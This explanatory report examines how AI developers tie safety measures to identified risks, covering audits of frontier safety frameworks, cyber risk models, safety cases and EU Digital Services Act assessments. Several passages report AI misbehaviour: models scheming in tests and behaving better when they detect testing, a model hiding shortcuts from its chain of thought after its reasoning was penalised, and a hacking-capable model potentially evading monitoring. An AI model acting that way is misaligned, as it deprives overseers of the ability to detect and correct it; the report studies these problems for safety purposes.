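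Developers have good reasons for using capabilities anyway. They can test a model's abilities before release, but they don't know how many people are planning an attack, and there are no past cases of the most serious harms to learn from. A lack of capability can also rule out a risk. Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets the threshold at the minimum abilities a model would need to do so. A model below that level should be unable to contribute much to the harm, however many people want to misuse it. The company also sets "alert thresholds" below the main ones to give itself time to prepare.

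The argument works best for models that are clearly below the threshold, and fewer leading models now are. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than it would like. OpenAI treats any single capability test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. Once a model crosses the threshold, its capability no longer determines how strong the safeguards must be.

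Google DeepMind partly responded in April 2026 by adding "tracked capability levels", which are thresholds for significant but less than severe harm, with proportionate measures. Safety measures now increase more gradually, but capability still triggers them.

### What the audits found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave a score, a supporting quotation and a reason for each framework on each criterion. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

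They also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (choosing and applying measures) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Companies have the least to copy from one another in analysis and evaluation, the stage that should connect a named risk to a sufficient measure. By contrast, a company could greatly improve its governance by copying its competitors. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. A developer that hasn't decided how much risk is too much can't show that a measure reduces the risk enough.

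Most companies scored close to zero on committing to look for unknown risks. For loss of control, companies usually described research directions rather than measures. They also tended to promise to develop mitigations instead of specifying them in advance, and often used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development.

These scores measure what companies have written down. A company may have excellent safeguards despite a vague framework, or may ignore a detailed one. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. Their demanding benchmark comes from earlier work by Campos and colleagues at the same organisation, SaferAI. Campos also co-wrote the Oxford comparison with ISO standards, so the two studies are not fully independent. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised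 their frameworks.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared companies' frameworks with the EU code without scoring them. Its *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) covers how companies choose which risks to address, and a companion indicator covers their measures. The institute found no public framework for three of the eight companies: DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

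The other five varied in how firmly they tied measures to thresholds. Anthropic's framework at the time described high-level outcomes rather than measurable procedures. OpenAI gave only illustrative examples, and Meta declined to prescribe a fixed set of measures. The link was most clearly broken at xAI, where the Future of Life Institute found that the listed measures did not correspond to the company's threshold. xAI did use targeted measures, including narrow filters for biological and chemical weapons in Grok 4, but its written framework linked measures to the threshold poorly.

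The comparison also includes a threshold that worked roughly as intended. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed below all the critical levels but set off an alert for cyberattacks. In response, the company tested more often and sped up its work on safeguards.

### One measure, several risks

Some of the difficulty would remain even if every company wrote a perfect framework, because measures and risks do not match one to one. The grid shows which measures for the biology model would act on each of three risks: a biological attack by a user, a biological attack by someone who has stolen the weights, and a cyberattack by a user.

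| Measure | Biological attack by a user | Biological attack with stolen weights | Cyberattack by a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for dangerous biology requests | Yes | No | No |
| Training to refuse harmful requests | Yes | Barely: a thief can undo it | Yes |
| Access for vetted users only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Monitoring and banning accounts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Protection of the weights | No | Yes | No |

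Three of the five measures act on two risks, and four of the five act on a biological attack by a user. A register with one risk and one measure per line would hide both facts. It might also hide a weakness visible in the grid, where protection against stolen weights depends almost entirely on one measure.

When a measure reduces several risks, a developer that recorded only one of them may remove it too soon. Suppose a developer started vetting users to reduce the risk of biological attacks and recorded only that reason. After improving its biology filter, it might decide that vetting was no longer necessary and open the model to everyone, including criminals who want help with hacking.

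It is also unclear how much credit each measure deserves. Suppose the filter stops 90% of would-be biological attackers and vetting independently stops half, so that together they stop 95%. Vetting stops 50% of attackers if it is the only measure, but adds only 5 percentage points if the filter is already there. Both figures are correct, and a developer could use the second to argue that vetting is hardly worth doing.

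Some risks can undermine the safety measures themselves. OpenAI warns that a model with advanced hacking skills and enough autonomy could get round monitoring and isolation, which would weaken the company's ability to track and reduce every other risk. A grid that matches measures to risks doesn't show this effect. It might list a biology filter only under biological risks, but the filter fails if the model, or someone using it, can switch it off.

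### How finely should a developer divide the risks?

A developer chooses how many lines its grid has, and that choice can determine whether it has to act. Suppose a company accepts any risk that would cause less than one disaster per thousand years. It estimates that biological attacks would cause two, which is over the limit. If it lists viruses, bacteria and toxins separately, at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, each is within the limit and none requires a new measure. A test of overall risk, like those in the AI Act and the EU code, prevents this, but only if the developer can add its risks together.

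Companies do change their risk categories. In 2025 OpenAI split its framework's "model autonomy" category into self-improvement, which kept its thresholds, and two research categories. These cover a model's ability to act alone over long periods and its ability to survive and copy itself without human help. OpenAI said the scenarios for these two were not yet mature enough. That may well be right, but those abilities no longer had thresholds of their own. In 2026 Google DeepMind, by contrast, merged misalignment and automated research into one area, as *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes.

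Dividing risks into narrower categories can be useful, as when it let Anthropic see that theft by insiders mattered little in one biological scenario. But each new category needs its own scenario, tests and estimate, and the measures may turn out the same, as they did for Google DeepMind's three kinds of misuse. It is sensible to stop when a further division would no longer change what the developer does.

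### Measures without a single target

Audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection make other safety measures more likely to work, but do not themselves block attacks or make a model less capable. Anthropic's policy, for example, lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously and requires the company to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. An employee who noticed that a filter was not running could then report it, whether the filter was for biology or hacking.

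Better oversight can greatly reduce risk by making safeguards more likely to work. Suppose a safeguard removes 80% of a risk if it works as described and none otherwise, and has an 80% chance of working. On average, it removes 64% of the risk. If better oversight raises that chance to 90%, the average rises to 72%, and the remaining risk falls from 36% to 28% of the original. Better oversight might improve all of the company's safeguards in this way. A rule requiring a named risk for each measure would give the company little reason to invest in oversight, or would lead it to list whistleblowing as addressing "all risks".

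A better entry would name the failure the measure guards against, such as managers releasing a model before its safeguards are ready. Stelling and colleagues found that the twelve companies they scored were weak in this area. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% on internal audit.

Experts rate such measures highly. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), by Uuk and colleagues, surveyed 76 experts in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The experts judged 27 measures from the literature. Three stood out: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, having third parties audit models before release, and assessing risks before release. For each, more than 60% of experts agreed it would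 be effective in all four areas of risk the survey covered. More than 40% also included each one in their preferred combination of measures.

This is evidence of what experts think, not of how well the measures work. Experts may also find it easier to agree on a general idea like auditing than on a particular filter whose flaws they know. Still, agreement among specialists in such different harms suggests that listing measures risk by risk could undervalue those that help across all risks. The three favourites (audits, incident reports and risk assessments) also support targeting, because they are ways to find out which risks need a measure.

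Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran into the same problem when they tried to classify AI safety measures. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri et al., 2025) collects 831 measures from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025 and sorts them by type of action rather than by risk.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | Board oversight, protection for whistleblowers |
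| Technical and security | Securing the model, controls on content |
| Operational process | Testing, staged release, response to incidents |
| Transparency and accountability | Documentation, reporting of incidents |

The four categories contain 23 subcategories. Only the second category consists mainly of changes to the model and the systems around it, which are the easiest measures to aim at one risk. The researchers also found that documents used terms such as "red teaming" for quite different activities, so two developers could record the same measure against the same risk and do different things. The database counts proposals, so it does not show which measures companies use or how well they work.

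### Records that go out of date

An accurate link between a risk and a measure can become inaccurate within a few months. Anthropic narrowed Fable's biology filter twice within six months of the first release. It also issued five versions of the policy behind the filter between late February and early July, one of which redefined the threshold for new biological weapons. By comparison, ISO reviews its standards every five years.

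Developers have rules for updating their risk assessments as their models change. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and promises an extra analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model in between. OpenAI repeats its process when a change makes an old report inapplicable, for example if it starts to let customers retrain a model. Google DeepMind first checks whether a new version is materially more capable and carries out a full assessment if the change could undermine its earlier conclusion.

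Most of these triggers depend on the model's abilities or on how the company offers it. The link can also break because of outside events, such as someone publishing a new jailbreak or a laboratory supplier no longer checking its customers. Google DeepMind and OpenAI monitor for such developments, but a developer will notice that one matters only if it has recorded what each measure relies on. For example, staff would know what to watch if the developer had recorded that vetting works because banned users can't easily open new accounts, but not if it had recorded only that vetting "reduces biological risk".

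Frequent revision also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a change reflects learning or backsliding. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. Anthropic's change log gives reasons for most amendments, which makes such changes easier to judge.

### Explanations written afterwards

A developer can also choose its measures first and find risks for them later, which is easy because most safeguards reduce some risk on any list. OpenAI expects that many deployments will need few safeguards beyond those it already has. Its staff would then often match existing measures to newly described paths to harm, rather than start with the path and look for the best response.

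Reusing a good safeguard is reasonable, and the exercise may still expose a path that no existing measure covers. But a completed form doesn't prove that anyone looked for uncovered paths. Astra's safeguards were probably a mix of reused and new measures. The refusals and classifiers built on those of earlier models, while the test that tempted the model to break into nearby systems was a direct response to the Hugging Face incident. The finished account describes both as measures against a named path.

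Dated records would help to distinguish the two. If a developer recorded the scenario and the required performance before choosing a measure, an auditor could compare the plan with the outcome. Current frameworks seldom allow this, since Google DeepMind may decide on specific mitigations only when a model reaches a threshold, and Anthropic no longer lists controls for future models. Both companies argue that they can't know so far ahead which measures will be appropriate. They could still record which alternatives they rejected and why, since such reasoning is difficult to invent convincingly later.

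## How can a developer show that a measure reduces the risk it is meant for?

To show that a measure works, a developer has to compare the risk with and without it. A record of why the developer chose the measure doesn't prove that it works. For the most serious harms, researchers can't estimate either level of risk from past accidents. They can instead model the chain of events that leads to the harm, test the AI model with and without the measure, and set out the results in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use.

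### Modelling a risk as a chain of events

A risk model calculates the expected harm from a scenario. The analyst lists the steps an attacker must complete and estimates the probability of completing each one, given that the attacker has completed the earlier steps. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that an attempt succeeds. Multiplying that chance by the number of attempts and the damage per success gives the expected harm. A safety measure changes one or more of these numbers.

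*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine such models for cyberattacks. One describes gangs of about ten people who attack small and medium-sized companies with ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Leaving AI aside at first, the researchers estimated that there are 10 such gangs, each making 200 attempts a year. The table tracks these 2,000 attempts.

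| Step | Probability of success | Attempts left |
|---|---|---|
| Break in through a flaw in a public web application | 60% | 1,200 |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 600 |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 420 |
| Find valuable data and backups | 85% | 357 |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 232 |
| Collect the data | 90% | 209 |
| Keep control of the malware from outside | 90% | 188 |
| Copy the data out | 85% | 160 |
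| Encrypt the files | 80% | 128 |

About 6.4% of the attempts succeed, or 128 a year. Each success does about $815,000 of damage, assuming the most likely values for ransom payments and recovery costs, so the gangs cause roughly $104 million of harm a year.

The calculation can help a defender choose between measures. Lowering the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 40% would prevent a fifth of the successful attacks, about 26 a year, while lowering the chance of collecting the data from 90% to 80% would prevent a ninth, about 14.

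The inputs are very uncertain. The researchers thought there could be anywhere from 1 to 40 gangs. Three ways of estimating each gang's attempts gave 150, 350 and 400 a year, and the researchers settled on 200. The two higher figures assume that about 10% of attempts succeed, which doesn't match the 6.4% in the finished model.

To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers asked cybersecurity experts how each number would change if attackers had a model that could solve hacking tasks of a given difficulty. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part, and they covered only this ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 imitate five different experts. Adding the AI of late 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two. The researchers attribute the decreases partly to the imitated experts giving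 narrower ranges than the original estimates.

The weakest assumption is that a score on a hacking test indicates how much a model would help a real gang. No data connect the two, so the estimates rest on judgement. For the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates of the added risk could be more than ten times the imitated experts'. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that people who disagree about the total can see which step they disagree about. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using similar risk models to express thresholds in numbers, so that developers know when they are approaching one.

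The models also leave out developers' safeguards, because they assume that attackers have full use of the AI. Murray and colleagues suggest adding the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards. Suppose AI would triple the gangs' harm to $312 million a year, and safeguards keep half of the gangs from using it. The safeguards would then reduce the harm to $208 million, preventing $104 million a year. But this result depends on the assumption that safeguards stop half of the gangs, which the developer has to support with tests.

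### Testing with and without the measure

The tester decides what counts as a failure and collects tasks that could provoke one. The tester then runs the tasks with and without the measure and compares the failure rates. Everything else should stay the same, or the difference might not come from the measure.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, used this method in 2025 to study scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Deliberative alignment trains a model in written rules, and developers also use it against harmful requests. According to Feakins and colleagues, it reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%.

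The result carries over to real use only if the models behave there as they did in the tests. OpenAI and Apollo found that the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, and behaved better when they did. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear when a model sees no sign of a test.

Even a low failure rate can mean many failures. If an agent carries out 1,000 tasks a day and schemes in 1% of them, it schemes ten times a day. Persistent attackers create a similar problem for safeguards against misuse. Suppose each attempt to misuse a model succeeds 10% of the time without a filter and 1% of the time with it. The filter prevents 90% of the successes among people who try once. But someone who makes 100 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, compared with almost 100% without the filter.

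Rare failures also take a lot of testing to rule out. If testers see no failures in 300 independent attempts, the true rate could still be about 1%, at 95% confidence. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure. And real attackers look for whatever works and share it, rather than choosing their methods at random.

The Frontier Model Forum notes that results depend on how closely a test resembles real conditions, including the money at stake and how many requests a tester can make. Many developers therefore give testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have. A safeguard has to both apply to the right requests and withstand attacks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) calls these coverage and robustness and discusses them in separate sections.

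A more direct test would compare how many attacks succeed with and without help from AI. Murray and colleagues consider such studies costly and sometimes impossible, since nobody can run a realistic trial of espionage with a state's best hackers. The studies also can't cover future models. Most tests therefore measure an intermediate result, and the developer needs a risk model to connect that result to the harm.

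### How much credit does each measure deserve?

As with the filter and vetting on the biology model, a measure's credit depends on which other measures the developer counts first. It also depends on whether the measures miss the same attempts. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts, and measure A alone would stop 80 of them while measure B alone would stop 50.

| Relationship between the measures | Attempts that get through | A stops, if counted first or second | B stops, if counted first or second |
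|---|---|---|---|
| They fail independently | 10 | 80 or 40 | 50 or 10 |
| Every attempt that passes A also passes B | 20 | 80 or 30 | 50 or 0 |
| B stops every attempt that passes A | 0 | 80 or 50 | 50 or 20 |

In the independent case, if B comes first, it stops 50 attempts and A stops 40 of the remaining 50, so the total is 90 in either order.

If every attempt that gets past measure A also gets past measure B, then B adds nothing to A, even if B looks useful when tested alone. This could happen if both measures look for the same suspicious words and an attacker avoids them. The developer can check for this overlap by testing the measures together. According to the Frontier Model Forum, combined tests can reveal weaknesses that appear only when working parts are put together, while separate tests make it easier to locate a fault. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because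 switching each measure on or off gives 4 combinations for two measures and 1,024 for ten.

One systematic way to share the credit is to use Shapley values, a method from game theory. Murray and colleagues use them to work out how much each part of an attack contributes to the risk that AI adds. The method averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors can be counted. If A and B fail independently, A contributes 80 when counted first and 40 when counted second, so it gets (80 + 40) / 2 = 60. B gets (50 + 10) / 2 = 30.

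Murray and colleagues apply the method to the logarithm of the risk, which suits measures whose effects multiply. A cuts successful attempts by a factor of 5, B by a factor of 2, and the two together by a factor of 10. A's share is then log 5 / log 10, or about 70%, which gives A credit for 63 of the 90 attempts and B for 27. Both calculations are sound but give different answers, so although tests can establish the joint effect, each measure's share of the credit is partly a convention.

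The most useful figure depends on the decision. A developer considering removing B should look at the 10 additional attempts that would get through. A developer that has no safeguards yet and can adopt only one should compare 80 with 50. A regulator that asks how much each measure reduces a risk should therefore specify which comparison it wants.

### When a measure hides the sign of a risk

Testers often rely on a sign of a risk, such as what a model writes about its plans. A measure can remove the sign and leave the risk in place.

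Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which this happened. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out what a model is trying to do. A penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to this model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

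The penalty made the model harder to monitor. A monitor that relied on the written reasoning would have missed about one in nine shortcuts before the penalty and more than one in three afterwards. Someone who counted only the open discussions would have concluded that the penalty had removed most of the problem. Google gives the run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

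Other companies have had similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that an error in the training of Claude Mythos exposed about 8% of the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), to the system that calculated its rewards. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time.

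The damage probably depends on what the reward system does with the reasoning. In some of OpenAI's training runs, the models that graded answers could also see the reasoning. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made its models harder to monitor, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with the company's analysis. A grader that can see the reasoning won't necessarily punish anything in it, whereas the penalty in Google's run applied directly to shortcuts.

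A developer can reduce this problem by checking the outcome in a second way that the measure does not affect. To look for shortcuts, testers could examine the finished work instead of the reasoning. If the number of requests that the biology model's filter flags falls from 100 a day to 40, attackers may have given up or learned to disguise their requests. Experts could find out more by reading a random sample of the conversations that the filter let through.

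### Do acceptable risks add up to an acceptable total?

Even after showing that each risk is acceptable, a developer must judge the total risk, as the AI Act and the EU code require. Expected harms are easy to add, whether or not the hazards are connected. If each of ten hazards has a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people in a given year, the expected number of deaths is 100 a year.

The chance of a disaster does depend on how the hazards are connected. If they are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is the 9.6% calculated earlier. If they always occur together, the chance is only 1%, but the disaster kills 10,000 people. A regulator that mainly wants to prevent very large disasters would consider the connected hazards worse, even though disasters are rarer and the expected number of deaths is the same.

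Relying on the same measure for several risks can link them. Suppose a company judges ten risks acceptable in separate assessments, each time because the same monitoring system would catch the problem. If that system fails, all ten risks rise at once. A comparison of average effects would miss this weakness of broad measures. A second measure that works differently would help, even if it looked redundant in each assessment.

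Covering every risk is also difficult. Murray and colleagues had to narrow their scenarios to make the estimates more accurate, so their nine models don't add up to the world's total risk from cyberattacks. The models measure harm in dollars, which makes the scenarios comparable but leaves out deaths, physical injuries and psychological harm. To add biological attacks to the total, someone would have to assign a dollar value to deaths.

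A developer might also want to offset an increase in one risk with a reduction in another. For example, a new model could help companies fix flaws in their software and reduce the expected harm from cyberattacks by $50 million a year, while adding $30 million a year of expected harm from biological attacks. On these figures, total expected harm falls by $20 million a year. But if each estimate has a margin of error of $40 million and the errors are independent, the difference has a margin of about $57 million (the square root of 40² + 40²), so nobody could tell whether the release would reduce or increase total harm.

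Offsetting one risk by reducing another is easier to defend when both risks affect the same people and involve the same kind of harm. The Act and the code also restrict offsetting, so a reduction in cyber risk can't make up for a biological risk that exceeds its own limit.

### Writing a safety case

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and they have since spread to fields such as healthcare, cars and high-rise buildings. A safety case for the biology model could have four parts:

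1. *Claim.* Releasing the model with its filter and vetting adds no more than a stated amount to the risk of a biological attack.
2. *Argument.* The developer breaks the claim into smaller ones. It has found the main ways the model could help an attacker, its safeguards block enough of them, thieves can't easily take the weights, and staff will quickly notice and fix new jailbreaks.
3. *Evidence.* Each of the smaller claims needs support, such as test results, a risk model or an outside review.
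4. *Assumptions.* The developer states what would undermine the argument and revises the case throughout the system's life.

The argument is necessary because evidence seldom proves a claim directly. Feakins and colleagues criticise an earlier example that presents evidence for the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without an argument connecting the two. Even if a model has failed every hacking test, someone still has to explain why those tests cover the attacks that matter.

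A case can also be less certain than any of its parts. Suppose it depends on five claims being true, and the developer is 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the developer can be only about 77% sure that all five are true.

In 2026, Feakins and colleagues drew up an illustrative case that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They support this claim by examining two hazards: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. For each, they describe measures during development, at release and afterwards. Their evidence includes the OpenAI and Apollo study, but they don't estimate the remaining likelihood of a catastrophe.

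Its weakest assumption is that these two hazards cover every route to catastrophe. Neither includes, for example, an attacker using the system to shut down power grids. A real case would include more hazards, but it would still depend on the developer's list being complete.

Companies have begun to publish similar documents. Anthropic's report on the Claude 4 safeguards, which the Frontier Model Forum cites, explains why the company considered the remaining risk low enough and what it must keep doing for the safeguards to stay effective. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on the key assumptions behind its assessment of loss of control.

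#### Do safety cases suit systems that nobody fully understands?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, argues that safety cases are badly suited to poorly understood systems. Engineers need to know how a system can fail before they can argue convincingly that it is safe. Leveson also warns of confirmation bias, because people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, when they should look for ways it might not be.

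This has happened with well-understood machines too. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe, because the type had flown for decades, and had treated the case as paperwork, a practice safety engineers call "paper safety".

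In a related objection, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

Feakins and colleagues reply that these objections apply to safety cases that developers write at the end of development to justify a release. They think developers should start the safety case when they design the system and keep working on it until they retire the system. Developers can then use the case to collect evidence about risks, and writing it can reveal gaps while there is still time to fill them.

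Some AI researchers have proposed countering confirmation bias more directly by having reviewers read a "risk case" against the system alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence, among others, has considered risk cases and rejected them. But they note that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases. The rejection therefore doesn't show that a risk case would be useless alongside a safety case.

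The replies are more convincing about confirmation bias than about the lack of understanding. Feakins and colleagues compare AI models with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not just because they don't crash in tests. But aircraft engineers can usually explain why a design decision prevents a particular failure, while AI developers often can't explain why training produced one behaviour and not another, so they have to rely more on tests. Starting the safety case earlier gives AI developers a better record of their decisions, but it doesn't provide that explanation.

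A safety case can still be useful for a poorly understood system if the developer is willing to conclude that the case has failed. For example, if staff can't explain why their tests cover the most dangerous uses of the biology model, they have a specific reason to restrict or delay it. Whether the company acts on it depends on who reviews the case and whether that person can stop the release.

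## What has happened where platforms must tailor measures to identified risks?

AI developers have only recently had to explain to regulators how their measures reduce particular risks. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has required the largest online platforms to do so since 2023. The duty applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together national regulators, counted 23 such platforms, including Facebook, TikTok, Temu and Wikipedia, and two search engines, Bing and Google Search.

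### Articles 34 and 35

Article 34 requires each provider to identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks that arise from the design of its service, how it functions and how people use it. The assessment must cover four areas:

- illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material or listings for counterfeit goods
- harm to fundamental rights, such as freedom of expression and privacy
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
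- gender-based violence, and harm to public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being

The provider considers how severe and probable each risk is, and how features such as its recommender system affect that risk. It must repeat the assessment every year and before launching a function likely to have a critical impact on the risks.

Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, "tailored to the specific systemic risks identified". It lists 11 kinds of measure that providers may use where applicable, such as changing a service's design, its terms and conditions or its algorithms. Independent firms audit the providers, which must publish the risk assessments and the audits.

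"Tailored" arguably demands more than "targeted", the word used in Article 9 of the AI Act, because it suggests that a measure must suit the risk as well as aim at it. But it does not require a separate measure for each risk. Under EU rules, auditors assess whether the measures "respond collectively to all the risks", so a provider can use one measure against several.

### Why the law discourages blanket measures

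Providers must give particular consideration to how their measures affect fundamental rights, and under a recital they should avoid unnecessary restrictions on the use of their services. A platform could reduce hate speech by deleting every post that compares people to animals, but it would also delete some political speech. Meta removed a video of a woman calling for protests in Cuba under a rule against such comparisons. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about posts, overturned the removal as disproportionate.

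Article 8 of the DSA forbids authorities to impose a general obligation on providers to monitor what users post or to look for signs of illegal activity. The EU's Court of Justice had already applied an earlier version of this ban. In 2012 it ruled out an order that would have made the social network Netlog filter everything its users stored, indefinitely and at its own expense, to catch copyright infringements. In 2019 it allowed national courts to order Facebook to remove posts identical or equivalent to one a court had already found illegal, so Facebook would have to look only for content that somebody had identified.

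Both provisions mainly count against broad restrictions on what people can say. They count much less against other broad measures, such as turning off autoplay for everyone, which removes no posts. Article 8 also restricts authorities rather than platforms, so a company can still choose to scan every upload.

### What the published assessments contain

Most large social media companies rate each risk before and after their measures. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026), a study from the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, compares these ratings. The table shows Meta's 2024 ratings, in which a higher tier means greater risk.

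| Risk | Facebook, before and after | Instagram, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | 5 → 2 | 4 → 2 |
| Hate speech | 4 → 2 | 4 → 2 |
| Infringement of intellectual property | 2 → 2 | 2 → 1 |

Facebook's measures did not change Meta's own rating for intellectual property infringement, though they may have had an effect too small to change the rating. The ratings reflect the combined effect of all the measures, so readers can't tell which ones worked. Companies are also hard to compare because Snapchat rates severity on three levels, Pinterest on four and TikTok on five, while Google uses no scale.

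X's assessment describes many of the risks on its service as extensions of offline risks, and stresses that "bad actors may stay a step ahead". Watolla objects that this shifts responsibility away from the platform. This framing can also affect which measures a platform chooses, because a company that blames its users is more likely to remove accounts than to change its own design.

The Oversight Board's *Reasonable, proportionate and effective?* (2025) reviews all the assessments and audits available at the time and finds that companies struggle to justify their measures. For each risk, one company listed its measures and concluded that they met the legal standard, with little evidence of the criteria it had used. Many others treated the 11 examples in Article 35 as a checklist, which tends to produce similar entries whatever the risk.

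A measure repeated across several risks may still suit some of them, since one measure can reduce more than one risk, as with AI safeguards. For example, platforms and civil society groups mention hash-matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known illegal material, as a response to terrorism, gender-based violence and child abuse. But a company should be able to explain why a measure works for each risk, and companies seldom do this in their assessments.

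YouTube, Facebook and Instagram do measure effects by estimating how often people view content that breaks their rules. If the figure falls, the rules and their enforcement may be working, although a milder measure might have worked as well. The figure also leaves out harm from content that the rules allow, such as hundreds of dieting videos shown to a teenager.

Audits add less than one might expect because most audit firms check the company's process rather than its conclusions. One firm examined meeting notes and dashboards to see whether the company had considered its options, including the 11 examples. According to the Oversight Board, auditors have more experience testing whether controls work than judging whether a less intrusive measure would be enough.

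The companies had not improved much by the second round of assessments. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the European civil society groups Liberties and EPD, reviews how platforms handle risks to elections and public debate. It describes the new assessments as consolidation rather than learning, and recommends that platforms publish measurable indicators so that outsiders can verify whether the measures work.

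### The regulators' own reports

The DSA requires the European Board for Digital Services to publish an annual report on the most prominent and recurrent risks and best practices for reducing them. The first came out in November 2025. Its key findings concerned mental health, the protection of minors and the effects of new technologies such as generative AI, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*.

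Watolla criticises the first report for listing measures without linking them to the risks or judging whether they work. For example, the report highlights false information during crises but omits the crisis protocols that LinkedIn, TikTok and X had adopted. Watolla also finds it hard to tell which source supports which claim and concludes that the report adds little to what companies and researchers had already published.

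Another of Watolla's criticisms, that the European Board covers only risks that have already materialised, seems to rest on a misreading. The study quotes the report's statement that it does not present an overview of "risks that would have materialised". The second report repeats that statement directly after explaining that a risk of harm differs from actual harm, so the regulators apparently meant that they were describing risks, whether or not harm had occurred.

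The second report, published on 1 July 2026, groups measures mainly by type of service and, within these groups, links some to a risk such as counterfeit goods or harm to minors. But the European Board for Digital Services again declined to call any measure a best practice or even a good practice. It warned that many companies may adopt a measure because it is cheap or easy, and that screen-time tools, for instance, don't necessarily work just because platforms offer them.

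This caution is understandable while the European Commission is investigating many of the same companies, which could cite any praise in their defence. But after three years, companies still have little official guidance on which measures suit which risks. Disinformation is a partial exception, because the Commission has said that complying with a code of conduct on disinformation may count as an appropriate measure under Article 35. This gives platforms a ready-made set of commitments for that risk.

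### What should "reasonable, proportionate and effective" mean?

The DSA doesn't define these words. The Oversight Board worries that platforms will therefore restrict too much speech out of caution. It proposes interpreting the words using the test that international human rights law applies to restrictions on expression.

- *Reasonable.* The rules are clear enough for users to follow, and the restriction has a legitimate aim, such as protecting other people's rights or public health.
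- *Proportionate.* The measure pursues a specific objective and is the least intrusive one that would achieve it. A platform might show a post to fewer people instead of deleting it.
- *Effective.* The company has figures to show that the measure works, asks the people it affects, and checks that it works fairly across languages and dialects.

The Oversight Board wants companies to apply the proportionality test both to the system as a whole and to a sample of individual decisions. A hate speech filter might look proportionate on average but still keep deleting protest videos.

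The test is harder to apply when harm builds up from many posts. A majority of the Oversight Board supported removing caricatures of Black people in the form of blackface, although harm is hard to trace to any single post. Members have often split over such cases. The test also comes from free expression law, which primarily binds governments, so it is more useful for decisions about speech than for decisions about unsafe toys on a marketplace.

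### The first fines

The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. By early December 2026 it had issued preliminary findings of a breach in 20 cases under the DSA as a whole, but had fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. Critics consider the Commission too hesitant, but it replies that its decisions must stand up in court and that it wants better services rather than fines for their own sake.

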